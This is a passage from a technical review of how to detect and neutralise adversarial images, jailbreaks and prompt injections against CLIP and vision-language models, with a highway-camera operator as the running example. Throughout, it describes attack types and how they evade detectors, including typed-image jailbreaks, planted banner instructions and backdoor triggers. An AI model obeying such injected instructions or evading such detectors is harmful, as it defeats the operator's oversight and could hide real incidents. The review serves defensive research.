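Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed groups of features to see how much each contributed, but only for a detector trained and tested on PGD with CIFAR-10 and the CLIP model ViT-B/16. At an FPR of 5%, the detector caught 74.10% of attacked images with only the category and balance features. Adding the clean-reference features raised this to 76.45%, adding the graph and smoothing features instead raised it to 83.95%, and adding the stability features instead raised it to 88.25%. With all 43 features, the detector caught 92.85%.

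The stability features require CLIP to process four versions of each image, the original and three altered copies. The table shows these results and the speed on an Nvidia A100, a data-center processor.

| Detector | Time per image | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 5.88 ms | Not reported |
| Response profile, one view | 12.83 ms | 86.55% |
| Response profile, four views | 29.27 ms | 92.85% |

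The one-view TPR comes from the version without stability features. Using four views takes about 16 milliseconds longer and catches another 6 of every 100 attacked images. The full detector can process 34 images per second, so one processor could check one frame per second from about 34 cameras.

For most operators, an FPR of 5% would be a bigger problem than the delay, because the detector would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 harmless images. The 92.85% also applies only to a known attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report AUROC for unseen attacks but no TPR at a fixed FPR, so an operator can't tell how many of those attacks the detector would catch at an acceptable false alarm rate.

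A related method, *VALD* (2026), uses transformed images to protect VLMs that answer in text. Its two detection stages pass some images as clean, and only the rest go through the most compute-intensive processing. Passing more images as clean saves compute but raises the risk of missing an attack. The transformations can also introduce mistakes. For one very noisy picture of two motorcycles, most of the altered copies led the model to report a third, and the final caption described three.

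### Attackers who know about the detector

In the tests so far, the attacks on the response-profile detector tried only to fool CLIP. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran attacks that tried to fool CLIP and evade the detector together, and they built these separately for each detector. The table gives the mean AUROC over the PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Flow attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
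| Response profile | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| k-nearest neighbors | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.3% | 73.2% |
| KDE | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| LID | 65.6% | 64.8% |

Against the same three attacks without evasion, the response profile had an average AUROC of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on STL-10 with the same type of CLIP model. Evasion therefore lowered the average by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on STL-10. A detector with an AUROC of 79.3% usually has to flag many harmless images to catch most attacks.

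The distance measures scored low because of the evasive attacks, not because they are poor in general. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found a similar drop on CLIP models, where the nearest-neighbor AUROC fell from nearly 100% to between 60% and 74% when the attack also reduced the distance score. Their results for LID ranged from 94.67% down to 31.56%, which is so far below 50% that the attacked images must usually have looked more normal than the clean ones. The researchers conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but only some of their results support this.

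The response profile's lead of roughly 10 points is hard to interpret. Vashagh and Razavi-Far write only that the attacks included "detector-aware optimization". They don't explain how the attacks balanced evasion against fooling CLIP, how long they ran, or how often they still changed the label. Evading the response profile means controlling dozens of features and several altered copies at once, which is harder to optimize than reducing one distance. The profile might be more robust, or the attack might have been too weak. GAIRAT also looked better than standard adversarial training until researchers improved the attack. It's safer to treat 79.3% and 83.8% as upper estimates of the detector's performance against a determined attacker.

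### From small photographs to road cameras

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, Tiny-ImageNet images 64 and STL-10 images 96. A highway frame is much larger, and the damaged car may fill only a small part of it. The transformations would also need new settings, because a shift of one pixel matters far more in an image 32 pixels wide than in a high-definition frame.

All the response-profile experiments attacked a CLIP model that was choosing from a list of labels, and the detector used that same model's embedding. An operator could run the detector alongside a VLM that answers in text, ideally one with the same vision encoder. If the encoders differ, an attack built on the VLM might disturb the detector's embedding less. Detection may still work in that case, since Krakover and colleagues attacked separate image classifiers and CLIP still detected most of the noise-like attacks.

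Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't test universal perturbations, image jailbreaks or text written into the picture. Written text would probably be hard for the stability features to catch, because it stays readable after a slight blur or shift.

They also leave changes in real-world conditions to future work. A fixed camera might make detection easier, because its frames look alike and normal profiles would vary little. But if the clean reference images show only flowing traffic, a crash scene with smoke, an overturned truck or an ambulance could also shift the profile enough to trigger a flag, and the system might then hold back the most important alerts. The operator would need to include clean frames of crashes in the reference set and should measure the FPR on them separately.

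## Detecting attacks from the model's internal state

An operator who runs an open-weight VLM can also screen inputs by examining the model's internal state as it processes them. Many attacks depend on how the language model combines the image with the accompanying text, which an image embedding does not capture. Most research on internal-state detectors covers jailbreaks, but some recent work also covers instructions written into images.

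### Why an attack leaves traces

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, about 24 to 34 in the small models discussed here. At each layer, every word fragment and image patch has a hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers that the next layer updates. The model computes these vectors for the whole input before it generates the first word of its answer. Detectors usually read the vector at the last position of the input because it can contain information from all earlier positions, including those of the image.

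A jailbreak only has to change the model's output. The attacker adjusts the input until the model starts its answer with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", but the middle layers' activations don't have to resemble those for a harmless request. If those layers still contain signs that the request is about hacking a database, a detector can use them even if the model complies.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that hidden states in text-only models separated jailbreak prompts from harmless ones without any fine-tuning. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had already used hidden states to detect jailbreaks of VLMs.

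Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, went further and changed the hidden states. They searched each layer for entries that make a jailbroken model refuse when set to near zero, and found that fewer than 2% of entries were enough. On LLaVA, suppressing these entries in a single layer raised the probability of the answer starting with "Sorry" from at most 0.1% to between 25% and 46%. Suppressing five times as many random entries raised it to at most 0.5%. Some advantage over random entries is expected, because they had chosen the entries to produce this effect. Stronger evidence is that entries found using only one collection of jailbreaks, JailBreakV, raised the probability to 18–30% on a different attack.

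### A safety classifier for every layer

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector called Learning to Detect (LoD) without using any jailbreaks. They started with 100 harmless inputs and 100 openly harmful ones, such as "How do I hack into sensitive government databases?" For each layer l, they trained a linear classifier

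C_l = sigmoid(w_l · e_l + b_l),

where e_l is the hidden state at the last position, w_l and b_l are learned, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the input is unsafe. They kept only the layers whose classifiers were at least 90% accurate on 100 further pairs. Accuracy passed 90% by the fourth layer.

The classifiers' outputs form a list S, with one probability per layer. On average, these probabilities were higher for jailbreaks than for harmless inputs, but lower than for openly harmful ones. The probabilities for jailbreaks and harmless inputs overlapped a lot at any single layer, so flagging an input whenever one layer's probability was too high gave an AUROC of only about 0.86 to 0.88.

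To use the whole pattern, Liang, Xu and colleagues added an auto-encoder, a small network that compresses the list into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on 320 harmless inputs, so it learned to reconstruct only harmless patterns well. The detector's score is the reconstruction error,

δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²,

where Ŝ is the reconstructed list.

Suppose a model has three layers. For a harmless question, the classifiers output 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, and the auto-encoder returns 0.06, 0.08 and 0.08. The score is 0.01² + 0.02² + 0² = 0.0005. For a jailbreak, the classifiers output 0.30, 0.70 and 0.60, but the auto-encoder returns 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20 because it was never trained to reproduce such a pattern. The score is 0.20² + 0.50² + 0.40² = 0.45, and any threshold between the two scores would flag only the jailbreak. The score measures how unusual the pattern is, so a harmless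 input with an odd pattern can also score high.

### Results on six unseen attacks

Liang, Xu and colleagues tested LoD on three small open VLMs (LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM) and six jailbreaks. FC-Attack puts the harmful request into a flowchart, JOOD transforms the input into an unfamiliar form, and HADES combines constructed images with perturbations. MML turns the request into a puzzle with mirrored writing and a scrambled list of words. VAJM perturbs the image, and UMK does the same and adds optimized text. The harmless inputs were 400 items from MM-Vet2, a general test of what VLMs can do.

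They compared LoD with five other detectors that need no training on attacks:

- MirrorCheck redraws the image from the model's caption.
- CIDER removes noise from the image and checks how this changes its similarity to the text.
- JailGuard makes eight altered copies of the input, has the model answer each one, and looks for disagreement.
- GradSafe computes the gradient that would push the model toward complying and compares it with gradients from known unsafe prompts.
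- HiddenDetect measures how close the hidden states in selected layers are to words of refusal.

The table gives each detector's lowest and highest AUROC over the three VLMs.

| Detector | FC-Attack | JOOD | HADES | MML | VAJM | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.64–0.73 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.43–0.50 | 0.51–0.66 | 0.35–0.91 | 0.26–0.75 |
| CIDER | 0.68–0.94 | 0.62–0.73 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.30–0.72 | 0.15–0.37 |
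| JailGuard | 0.47–0.74 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.44–0.80 | 0.42–0.70 |
| GradSafe | 0.68–0.96 | 0.36–0.89 | 0.40–0.89 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.53–0.98 | 0.03–0.94 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.60–0.91 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.33–0.70 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.72–0.87 |
| LoD | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |

Averaged over the six attacks, LoD also did best on every model, and it was the fastest.

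| Detector | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.596 | 2.0–3.1 |
| CIDER | 0.443 | 0.567 | 0.485 | 0.8–1.4 |
| JailGuard | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.592 | 15.2–21.2 |
| GradSafe | 0.635 | 0.941 | 0.644 | 0.9–1.1 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.829 | 0.4–0.9 |
| LoD | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.3–0.6 |

LoD's worst result was 0.880, for MML on CogVLM. MML is also the only attack on which another detector, GradSafe, did better.

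An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to give harmless inputs higher scores than attacked ones. GradSafe's 0.03 for UMK on LLaVA is the extreme case, since an attacked input scored higher than a harmless one in only about 3 of 100 random pairs. Reversing the score would turn 0.03 into 0.97, but it would also turn GradSafe's 0.99 for MML on the same model into 0.01. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell whether to reverse the score.

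The other detectors' individual figures are less reliable than the averages. When Liang, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with more inputs, GradSafe's AUROC for FC-Attack on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.96 to 0.60, and HiddenDetect's for MML on LLaVA rose from 0.33 to 0.58. With hundreds of inputs per attack, changes that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so these detectors' scores must depend heavily on which inputs are used. LoD's averages changed by less than 0.001.

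The running times are for one Nvidia A800 processor, except for GradSafe on Qwen2.5-VL, which needed four. LoD's time includes reading the input, which the VLM has to do anyway before it can answer, so the extra delay could be much shorter than the time in the table. Training the classifiers and the auto-encoder took 14 seconds. JailGuard is slow because the model has to write eight answers.

### Allowing only 1% false positives

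LoD is less ready for deployment than these AUROCs suggest, because its results at a low FPR are much weaker. The table shows its results on LLaVA with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. The last column comes from an earlier version of the same paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which took its harmless inputs from another VLM test, SEED-Bench.

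| Attack | AUROC (MM-Vet2) | TPR at 1% FPR (MM-Vet2) | TPR at 1% FPR (SEED-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | 0.990 | 47.7% | Not tested |
| JOOD | 0.967 | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| HADES | 0.999 | 98.0% | 100% |
| MML | 0.965 | 0% | 100% |
| VAJM | 0.996 | 79.7% | 100% |
| UMK | 0.976 | 22.3% | 100% |

With MM-Vet2, LoD caught an average of 48.7% of attacks on LLaVA, 76.4% on Qwen2.5-VL and 71.7% on CogVLM, but it caught no MML attacks on any of the three. GradSafe and HiddenDetect caught fewer attacks on average, with rates of 9.0% and 26.5% on LLaVA.

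The AUROC can be 0.965 while the TPR is zero because the MML attacks all get nearly the same score. In the earlier version, their scores on LLaVA ranged from 0.44 to 0.54. Most harmless inputs scored far lower, but the highest from MM-Vet2 reached 0.75. An AUROC of 0.965 implies that about 3.5% of harmless inputs score higher than a typical MML attack. A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs therefore misses every MML attack, while one that flags 5% would catch nearly all of them. SEED-Bench inputs did not cause this problem because none scored above 0.24.

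Liang, Xu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that 90% of a held-out set of harmless inputs fall below it. That threshold catches most attacks, including MML, but an operator who used it should expect to flag roughly one harmless input in ten.

### Safe inputs or familiar ones?

The average harmless input from MM-Vet2 scored 11 times as high on LLaVA as the average one from SEED-Bench, so the layer classifiers may be responding to something besides harm. Their harmless training examples came from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures, such as "Is the light vehicle tall and large?" Their harmful examples came from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, most of which are for help with a task. The two groups therefore differ in form as well as safety, and a classifier could reach 90% accuracy using either difference.

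Liang, Xu and colleagues removed one possible giveaway by using the same image generator for both groups. They also tried a different list of harmful requests, HarmBench, and the average AUROCs barely changed. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of list, but HarmBench has the same form as AdvBench, and the harmless examples stayed the same.

A more relevant check used harmless exam questions about art, computer science and mathematics. Their average scores were between 0.03 and 0.13, similar to MM-Vet2 and well below the attacks' averages of 0.22 to 0.90, so unfamiliar subject matter alone doesn't seem to trigger the detector. But the FPR depends on the few highest scores, and averages reveal little about those. One harmless input that scored higher than an MML attack was a request to "Write Python code to generate a similar figure", which is a task rather than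 a question about a picture's contents. The most direct test would put harmless content into an attack's format, such as a flowchart for baking bread or a mirrored-word puzzle about gardening.

Gan and colleagues showed how much the harmless training data can matter. At every few layers, their detector, JDJN, reads the entries they had linked to jailbreaks and passes them to a linear classifier. They trained three versions with the same jailbreaks but different harmless data. The table gives the FPR of each on LLaVA.

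| Harmless training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text-only prompts | Screenshots (ScreenSpots) | Phone screens (AndroidControl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| MM-Bench | 16.8% | 0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Text-only prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

Each version made no errors on the kind of harmless data it was trained on, so an ordinary test would have revealed no problem. Gan and colleagues blame superficial cues. MM-Bench allows only the answers A, B, C and D, and the text-only prompts have no image, so a classifier can separate either from jailbreaks without learning anything about harm. On another VLM, MiniGPT-4, the version trained on MM-Bench flagged 86.5% of the harmless text-only prompts.

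JDJN's detection rate also depends on which jailbreaks it trains on. When trained on the varied JailBreakV collection, it caught 94.2% of inputs from a perturbation attack that it hadn't trained on, at an FPR of at most 5%. When trained only on FigStep, in which the request appears as text in an image, it caught 52.4%. LoD trains on no attacks, so it avoids this dependence, but it still depends on the harmless examples it trains on.

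None of these tests used ordinary user traffic. The screenshots probably come closest. Even JDJN's best version wrongly flagged 1.2% to 2.2% of them. Some of its other false alarms came from harmless requests that touch on violence, such as one for the key events of World War II. Crash footage might cause similar errors.

LoD and JDJN look for signs of a harmful request. A perturbation that makes a VLM overlook a crash involves no such request, so these detectors could easily miss it.

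### Looking up similar inputs

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) covers prompt injection, which is closer to the threat the operator faces. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants instructions in material the model processes, for example on a roadside banner. The detector keeps a library of hidden states from about 45,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 attacks, a mix of jailbreaks and injections in text and images.

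SALLIE runs a new input through the VLM once, without generating an answer. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the k most similar hidden states in the library and calculates what share of them came from attacks. The input's score is the average of these shares over the layers. For example, with k = 5 and three layers, an input might have 4, 5 and 3 attacks among its neighbors. The shares would be 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, giving a score of 0.8, and SALLIE would flag the input if the threshold were 0.65.

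Someone has to choose k, the range of layers, how far to compress the vectors, and the threshold. Azov and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- Shared settings reuse the same values on every VLM.
- Threshold-only calibration keeps the other shared settings but chooses a new threshold for each VLM.
- Full calibration chooses everything again for each VLM.

The thresholds were set on validation data to miss as few attacks as possible while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. The shared settings were chosen using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, with Gemma-4-E2B held out to test whether they would carry over to another model. The table gives F1 scores on separate test data.

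| Model | Inputs | Shared settings | New threshold | Full calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 (held out) | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4 (held out) | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

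Flagging every input would give an F1 of about 0.75 on text and 0.74 on images. With the old threshold, the detector on Gemma-4 had a lower F1 than that. With a new threshold, it caught 623 of 646 attack images and flagged 3 of 460 harmless ones. On text, it caught 609 of 913 attacks and flagged 14 of 600 harmless inputs.

### Moving a detector to another model

The Gemma-4 result is encouraging, but only the method transferred between models. Each VLM represents inputs differently, so Azov and colleagues had to run the whole library through Gemma-4 and store its hidden states before they could look anything up. They then needed labeled validation data to set the threshold. An operator who replaces or updates a VLM should expect to repeat both steps.

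A new threshold also isn't always enough. On Gemma-3, detection of image attacks improved only with full calibration, and on SmolVLM2 it stayed weak whatever the settings. Full calibration can also make results worse. On Phi-3.5 images, it caught every attack but flagged 10.7% of harmless images, while the simpler method caught 97.5% of attacks and flagged no harmless images. The extra tuning may have fitted the validation data too closely.

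That 10.7% is also about a hundred times the 0.1% that Azov and colleagues aimed for. Gemma-3's realized FPR on text was 6.0%. An operator therefore can't assume that an FPR measured on one set of harmless inputs will hold on another. These inputs were again benchmark data, not user traffic. Even the result of 0 false alarms in 460 is compatible with a true FPR of up to 0.8%. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,700 harmless images without a false alarm.

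The misses varied just as much by source. On Gemma-3, the fully calibrated detector caught 99% of the image injections in VPI-Bench but none of the 140 in Astra. On Phi-3.5, it caught every injection in both sets and all the FigStep images. However, FigStep may not have been new to the detector. The library includes images from JailBreakV, and Gan and colleagues note that some of those came from FigStep.

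Training can also make a detector's results vary. Azov and colleagues also tested RCS-KCD, a similar detector that first trains a small network to reshape the hidden states. On Gemma-3 text, three training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. SALLIE trains no network and gives the same result every time.

HiddenDetect and JailGuard did poorly in this comparison too. With its threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, HiddenDetect, which was designed only for jailbreaks, missed every FigStep image and 91% of the image injections. JailGuard, with its original threshold, missed 61% of the FigStep images and 44% of the image injections, and flagged 13% of harmless images.

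SALLIE takes 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to check a text of 1,000 tokens. An image takes 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, not counting the vision encoder, and most of that time is usually spent searching the library. Compressing the vectors to 64 numbers cut the search time on Gemma-3 from about a second to under 50 milliseconds and kept accuracy almost the same.

### Access to the model

LoD, HiddenDetect, JDJN and SALLIE need the VLM's hidden states, and GradSafe needs its gradients. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get both. A customer who uses a commercial model through an API normally receives only its answers, so only the provider can run such a detector on the model itself.

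An API customer can instead use a second model to check each input for attacks. In Azov and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-Mini missed 33% of the FigStep images and 23% of the image injections, and it flagged 0.2% of harmless images. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 38% of the FigStep images and 75% of the image injections. Both are small models from 2025, and current ones may do better.

Another option is to run a small open VLM alongside the commercial one and apply a detector like SALLIE to the small model's hidden states. Azov and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. It would probably work better for text written into an image, which both models can read, than for a perturbation optimized against the commercial model.

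## What to do with a flagged input

Flagging an attacked image prevents harm only if the operator then treats it differently. The options range from refusing to answer, which takes almost no computation, to asking a person to review the image. They also differ in what happens to harmless images flagged by mistake.

### Refusing to answer

Refusal suits a public chatbot. A jailbreak does harm through the model's answer, so withholding the answer prevents the harm, and a harmless user can try another picture.

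Refusing to process flagged frames suits a road camera less well. If an attacker has hidden a crash, refusal leaves it unreported, which is what the attacker wanted. Refusal also causes misses when nobody is attacking, because the system discards any clean crash frame that the detector flags by mistake.

### Cleaning the image

DiffPure, a cleaning method from 2022, adds random noise to an image to mask the perturbation. It then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into natural ones. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image's detail.

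*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) found that light cleaning with DiffPure doesn't fully remove a perturbation but leaves something close to random noise, which is also a problem for many VLMs. Adding random noise to a clean image raised MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic responses from 34.8% to 44.1%. Cleaning attacked images with DiffPure lowered the rate to about the same level, from 53.6% to 45.0% for a perturbation of 16/255 and from 67.2% to 44.5% for 64/255.

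They therefore fine-tuned the vision encoders of three VLMs on noisy images and safety examples, which took about three hours on one processor. They call the combination DiffPure-VLM because input images pass through DiffPure before reaching the fine-tuned model. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave toxic responses to 1,200 prompts chosen to elicit such responses, with image perturbations of 32/255.

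| Fine-tuned model | Attacked image | Attacked image after DiffPure | Clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 70.6% | 33.4% | 29.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.5% | 43.9% | 43.6% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 53.7% | 13.6% | 16.0% |

Cleaning removed nearly all the toxic responses the attack had added. Those that remain come from the prompts and the models' own weaknesses, which no image filter can fix. Fine-tuning lowered two models' scores on clean images in the general MM-Vet test. InternVL2 fell from 59.9 to 56.2 and LLaVA from 33.0 to 30.3, while MiniGPT-4's score barely changed.

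DiffPure looks even stronger against attacks designed to produce one particular output. *Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on perturbations that make a VLM follow an attacker's instruction, and it cut the average ASR from between 91% and 100% to zero on all three models. But an answer took 7.2 seconds instead of 3.3, and cleaning garbled the text in pictures. Asked for the total price of two bottles of wine, a model gave the correct $249.98 from the original picture and $233.98 from the cleaned one. A highway operator who cleaned every frame might garble the text on road signs and distance markers too, which is a good reason to clean only flagged frames.

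### Correcting only flagged images

The most direct tests of selective treatment use CLIP as an image classifier. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattacks. An attack moves an image's embedding to the wrong place, so the defender alters the image again to push the embedding away from there. If f is the vision encoder, the counterattack looks for the δ that maximizes

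‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with no color value changing by more than 4/255.

This needs no label, but the only instruction is "away". On a clean image, it pushes a correct embedding away too.

To avoid this, Xing and colleagues first add weak random noise n and measure how far the embedding moves in relation to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

Attacked images move unusually little under weak noise, so the method counterattacks only when τ is below 0.2. Over 16 datasets, accuracy on images attacked at 1/255 rose from 2.70% to 39.17%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. The change on clean images varied widely by dataset. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points on ImageNet and rose by 10.7 points on a set of satellite images, where random noise alone did just as well. A later comparison, *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), found a larger loss on ImageNet, from 68.1% to 54.7%.

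*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) traced much of this loss to the threshold. Attacked images are more stable than clean ones under weak noise, but under strong noise their embeddings move much further, and the two groups are easier to separate. The method therefore tests each image with noise of 24/255 and counterattacks only if the embedding moves by more than 0.85. The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets, with attacks at 4/255.

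| Treatment | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| Counterattack on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| Counterattack with the original threshold | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Counterattack with the new threshold | 73.2% | 69.6% |

Compared with treating every image, the new threshold raised accuracy by 52 points on clean images and lowered it by 1.3 points on attacked ones. It left about 90% of clean images untreated, and the test takes only one extra pass through the encoder. The threshold was chosen on the same eight datasets, so these results are somewhat optimistic. But on ImageNet and four variants of it, the average of clean and attacked accuracy still rose from 56.1% with the original threshold to 66.2% with the new one.

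The new test fails on encoders hardened by adversarial training, because clean and attacked images move by similar amounts on these encoders. An operator may therefore be unable to combine the two defenses directly. Xing and colleagues partly solved this problem for their own method by measuring τ with the original CLIP and counterattacking on the hardened encoder. This raised FARE's accuracy on attacked images from 20.00% to 33.85% and lowered its clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

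Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, compared selective and universal treatment with a different correction. It averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of the image, then moves the original embedding f toward that average and slightly past it:

f_new = f + 1.2 × (f_average − f).

Of two existing methods, AOM applies this correction to every image, and Defend-CLIP applies it only to images that a noise test flags. ReACT-CLIP also corrects only flagged images but varies the strength of the correction. The table shows accuracy averaged over 12 datasets.

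| Method | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Every image (AOM) | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 13.33% |
| Flagged images (Defend-CLIP) | 62.70% | 47.42% | 46.85% | 10.64% |
| Flagged images, variable strength (ReACT-CLIP) | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.83% |

Defend-CLIP is 12 points more accurate than AOM on clean images but 8 points less accurate on the weakest attacks, some of which it fails to flag. Based on these figures, correcting every image would give better overall accuracy only if attackers had altered more than about 59% of incoming images.

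ReACT-CLIP sets the noise level for each image by testing how far its embedding moves under weak noise (d₁) and stronger noise (d₂). It computes r = (d₂ − d₁)/d₁ and makes the noisy copies with a noise level of 0.03 + 0.042r. For example, movements of 0.2 and 0.4 give r = 1 and a level of 0.072, while movements of 0.2 and 0.8 give r = 3 and a level of 0.156. AOM and Defend-CLIP always use 0.1, which is too little for strong attacks. ReACT-CLIP also has a better detector, which checks whether the predicted labels change when the image is slightly altered. It left alone 95.4% of the clean images that CLIP classified correctly, compared with 74.2% for the noise test by itself.

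Some corrections reduce accuracy on clean images so little that restricting them to flagged inputs hardly affects overall accuracy. Malik, Naseer and Khan averaged CLIP's predictions over altered copies of every image, giving more weight to reliable copies. Accuracy on attacked images reached 61.55%, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. With a correction like this, a detector would mainly save computation by limiting the correction to flagged images.

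In all three studies, the attackers targeted CLIP without knowing about the correction, so accuracy on attacked images would probably be lower against an attacker who knew about it.

### Removing a few visual tokens

An operator with access to a VLM's internals can also edit the visual tokens that the language model receives, rather than the pixels. These tokens are a series of vectors representing the image, and most correspond to small patches of it. Zhang and colleagues set short runs of tokens to zero in attacked images. This made little difference in most positions but stopped the attack in a few, so the attack's effect depends on a small share of the tokens even though the perturbation covers the whole image.

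Their method, Gradient Token Masking, looks for those tokens in a single pass forward and back through the model. It takes h, the hidden state from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, and gives each visual token e_j the score

s_j = ‖∇_{e_j} ‖h‖₂‖₂,

which measures how much a small change to that token would alter the length of h. It then sets the highest-scoring 5% of tokens to zero and lets the model answer. With 600 visual tokens, it would remove 30.

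| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction, built for one prompt (three VLMs) | 90.5–99.6% | 0–1.6% |
| Universal image that forces a fixed phrase | 100% | 0–5.5% |
| Jailbreak by perturbation | 68.2–97.3% | 0–0.9% |
| UMK jailbreak, which alters image and text | 98.2% | 24.6% |

With token removal, an answer took 3.50 seconds instead of 3.28, and MM-Vet scores hardly changed. The method is far faster than DiffPure and nearly as effective against perturbations. It is less effective against UMK, presumably because the optimized text stays in the prompt.

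The method is also weaker when the attacker's answer begins with the same word as the normal one: 24.55% of these attacks still succeeded, compared with 0.91% when the first words differed. Zhang and colleagues designed the score for this situation and prove that it ranks tokens correctly if h points in the direction that drives the rest of the attacker's answer. The attacks that still succeeded suggest that it often doesn't. A highway operator would do better to ask "Has there been a collision?" than to ask for a description, because a false "no" differs from a true "yes" at the first word, while true and false descriptions can both start with "The image shows".

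A high score indicates influence, malicious or not. In a clean frame, the most influential tokens might be those showing the damaged car. The MM-Vet results suggest that this rarely matters for ordinary questions, but nobody has tested it on small, distant crashes. Removing tokens only from flagged frames would limit the risk. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to a different problem, models that an attacker has altered to produce a chosen output when an image contains a trigger. Its method removes visual tokens only from images in which it detects a trigger. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, and performance on clean images hardly changed.

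### Adding guidance to the prompt

A customer who can't change a model's internals can still add to its instructions. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) first uses a small commercial model to sort each image and its text into one or more of 45 categories, such as fraud or malware. Each category has a list of things the VLM should and shouldn't do, and most also include an order to refuse or to steer toward safe information. If several categories apply, SHIELD applies the strictest order. It then adds this guidance to the user's request and sends everything to the VLM.

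Ren and colleagues tested five VLMs on 100 harmful requests from each of five collections. They counted how often each model complied and how often it gave a meaningless reply; in the remaining cases, it refused.

| Model | Complied, before | Complied, after | Meaningless, before | Meaningless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 56% | 17% | 16% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% | 52% | 9% | 9% |
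| Qwen2-VL | 57% | 60% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% | 61% | 12% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% | 12% | 73% | 36% |

Compliance rose on two of the five models, Qwen2-VL and Llama, although the paper describes these results as consistent improvements. The increase on Qwen2-VL is small enough to be chance. Compliance doubled on Llama, which is probably not chance, but Llama also refused much more often, in about 52% of cases instead of 21%. Results depended heavily on the attack. Compliance with image perturbations fell from 37% to zero on LLaVA-1.5, while compliance with FigStep's typed requests rose from 66% to 86% on Qwen2-VL.

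The results may be modest partly because SHIELD's "hard block" is only an instruction to the VLM, which can ignore it. Blocking the request in ordinary software would be more reliable. Sorting each input took 1.2 to 2.7 seconds. The study didn't test harmless inputs, so it is unknown how much SHIELD reduces performance on them.

SHIELD's categories all concern harmful requests, so it is of little use to a highway operator. The operator could write a rule for flagged frames, such as telling the model to ignore any instructions in the scene. That might help against a banner, but a perturbation contains no instruction for the model to recognize and ignore.

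### Asking a second model

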